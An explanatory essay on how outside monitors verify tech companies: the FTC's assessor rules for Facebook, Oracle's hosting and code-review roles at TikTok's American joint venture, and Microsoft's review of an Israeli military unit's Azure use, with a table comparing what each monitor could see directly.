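In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, and a new order took effect in April 2020. Facebook still selects its assessor, but the FTC and a committee of independent board members must approve the choice. Facebook cannot remove the assessor without the committee's consent. The FTC said the assessor must now "look under the hood" instead of relying only on management's word.

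The order turns this into specific rules:

- No finding may rely primarily on what management says.
- The assessor must identify the evidence for its findings and explain why it is sufficient.
- Facebook must disclose all material facts to the assessor.
- The assessor meets the board committee every quarter, partly without management present.
- The assessor must give the FTC its documents within ten days of a written request, and cannot refuse on grounds of confidentiality.
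- Facebook must report to the assessor and the FTC within 30 days of confirming that an outside party has misused the data of 500 or more users.

If the reporting rule had existed in December 2015, Facebook could not legally have confirmed the sale to Cambridge Analytica without telling PwC. But the rule depends on Facebook to investigate and confirm each incident. Facebook can also withhold material from the assessor if it has a reasonable claim of legal privilege. Unlike the reforms in Gujarat, the order includes no random assignment of assessors or unannounced back-checks.

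FTC commissioner Rohit Chopra voted against the settlement. Chopra (2019), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra*, pointed out that Facebook's failures had occurred while PwC was assessing it, and that monitors often lack independence from the firms that pay them. His main concern was Facebook's incentives. He thought the order would let the company decide how much data to collect as long as it kept a paper trail.

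The first assessment under the new order, by the consulting firm Protiviti, was more critical than PwC's. Protiviti stated that it had not relied primarily on management's assertions. It found that Facebook had laid the foundations for improvement. MLex reports that it also found gaps and weaknesses, and that Facebook and the FTC redacted some details before publication. The new rules may explain the difference, but Protiviti was also a different firm, working after a scandal that had embarrassed PwC.

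In 2023 the FTC began proceedings to tighten the order, citing "several gaps and weaknesses" that an independent assessor had identified, according to the privacy professionals' association IAPP. The FTC (2023) proposed barring Meta, Facebook's parent company, from releasing any new or modified product until the assessor confirmed in writing that the company's privacy programme had no material gaps. This would give the assessor far more power, but it would also give Meta a much stronger reason to pressure the assessor, because an unfavourable report could delay a profitable product.

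### Oracle's three roles at TikTok

In 2024 Congress passed a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell its American business or face a ban. Officials feared that China's government could obtain Americans' data or manipulate what they saw. A joint venture called TikTok USDS took over the American business in January 2026. According to Fortune (2026), the software company Oracle and the investment firms Silver Lake and MGX each own 15 per cent of it, and ByteDance owns just under 20 per cent.

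Oracle owns part of the venture, stores its American user data, and helps review its software. Before the deal, it already hosted the data and reviewed the software under Project Texas, TikTok's earlier plan to reassure the American government, so the main change is that Oracle is now a shareholder.

As the host, Oracle can probably see directly which accounts log in to its servers, which machines connect to them and how much data they transfer, as cloud companies generally can. TikTok (2025) said that protected American data were in Oracle's cloud by default, behind "controlled and monitored gateways", and that only approved staff had access. These assurances covered data that TikTok classed as protected, so Oracle would also have to check that the classification was right.

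The gateways cannot stay closed, because the venture promises that people abroad will still be able to discover American creators. Some data therefore have to leave, and someone must decide which data may pass. Senator Markey's office has asked whether data about users or models could flow back to ByteDance. A model trained on Americans' behaviour contains information about that behaviour even if the original records never leave Oracle's servers.

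Oracle's role in reviewing the software is less clear. In testimony to Maryland's legislature in 2024, TikTok said that Oracle would inspect all source code entering the secure environment, then compile the app and deliver it to the app stores. Building the app from the code it had inspected would have let Oracle avoid a problem that troubled Huawei's evaluation centre. But in an announcement that Silver Lake posted, the joint venture said that it would review the code itself with Oracle's assistance, which could range from full inspection to occasional advice.

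Senator Edward Markey (2026) wrote to Oracle in May, more than four months after the deal closed, to ask whether its employees would review any code, whether they would check that the venture had done so, and whether anyone had finished reviewing ByteDance's original code. He said Oracle had refused his staff's repeated requests for a briefing. That he still had to ask such basic questions suggests Oracle had not published any findings by then.

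Reading the code would also leave the recommendation algorithm's learned weights unexamined. ByteDance licenses TikTok's algorithm to the venture, and what it shows people depends on these weights as well as on its code. The venture says it will retrain the algorithm on American data. Markey objects that the venture has not explained how this would work or how it would prevent manipulation. He also worries that someone could hide malicious code in an urgent security update, which reviewers would be under pressure to approve quickly.

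A proof of training data could provide some of the missing evidence by showing whether the venture started training from random weights or from ByteDance's, and whether the declared American data produced the resulting model. But recommendation systems often learn continuously from new behaviour, and Choi and colleagues' method can handle this only if the data arrive in large batches.

Oracle, like the cloud companies that own shares in their AI customers, could lose business and the value of its stake by reporting a serious problem. It would also suffer if someone else exposed a problem it had concealed, but the chance of that is hard to judge because so little information is public. An outside auditor with access to Oracle's gateway records would make exposure more likely without requiring Oracle to sell its shares.

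### What Microsoft could learn about Unit 8200

In the Microsoft case, the company running the servers was checking on its customer. In August 2025, the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence agency, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls. Israel's military denied that Microsoft was working with it to store or process data.

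Microsoft's terms forbid customers to use its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. They also promise customers privacy, and Microsoft decided not to read the Israeli defence ministry's files to see whether the ministry had broken the rules. It hired the law firm Covington & Burling to lead a review based on Microsoft's own business records, including financial statements, internal documents, and employees' e-mails and messages.

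A cloud provider's records can show how much storage a customer uses, which country the servers are in, and which AI services it pays for, but not whether the stored files contain phone calls. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft had therefore disabled certain storage and AI services for a unit within the ministry. Smith did not name Unit 8200. Microsoft's cybersecurity work for Israel continued.

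The journalists had sources who knew what the recordings were and how the unit used them, which Microsoft's records did not show. Smith acknowledged that some of these sources had information that Microsoft could not obtain without breaking its privacy commitments. Microsoft could then check whether its records fitted the journalists' account. The records could also have fitted an innocent explanation, so the case for surveillance still depended mainly on the sources.

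Disabling the services did not delete the data. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved its recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the August article, more than a month before Microsoft acted. Microsoft could tell that the customer no longer used its servers, but not what happened to the copies.

Microsoft also had a conflict of interest, since it was investigating its own customer through a law firm it had hired. It still acted against the customer, but only after public reports and employee protests had put it under pressure to do so.

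### What each monitor saw

| Monitor | What it could see directly | What it took from others |
|---|---|---|
| PwC at Facebook | Documents, staff at work and the operation of selected controls | Management's description of the controls and of how Facebook enforced its rules |
| Oracle at TikTok | Storage, connections and logins on its own servers, and whatever code it reviews | ByteDance's original code, TikTok's definition of protected data, and the venture's account of retraining |
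| Microsoft and Unit 8200 | Its own records of storage, location, services and payments | The journalists' account of what the data were and how the unit used them |

PwC had formal duties and a regular schedule, but it depended most on management. Oracle can better verify where TikTok's data are and who has access to them, though it may have to rely on the venture's account of what the algorithm learned. Microsoft did not need to ask its customer where the data were, because it had to keep accurate billing records to get paid.

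Microsoft did not notice the problem from these records alone. In May 2025, after earlier press reports, it announced that a review had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza or that the ministry had broken its terms. Four months later it found enough in its business records to disable part of the ministry's service. The two reviews covered somewhat different questions, but Microsoft had much the same kind of records for both. By September it also had an allegation specific enough to check, which named a unit, a country and a type of data.
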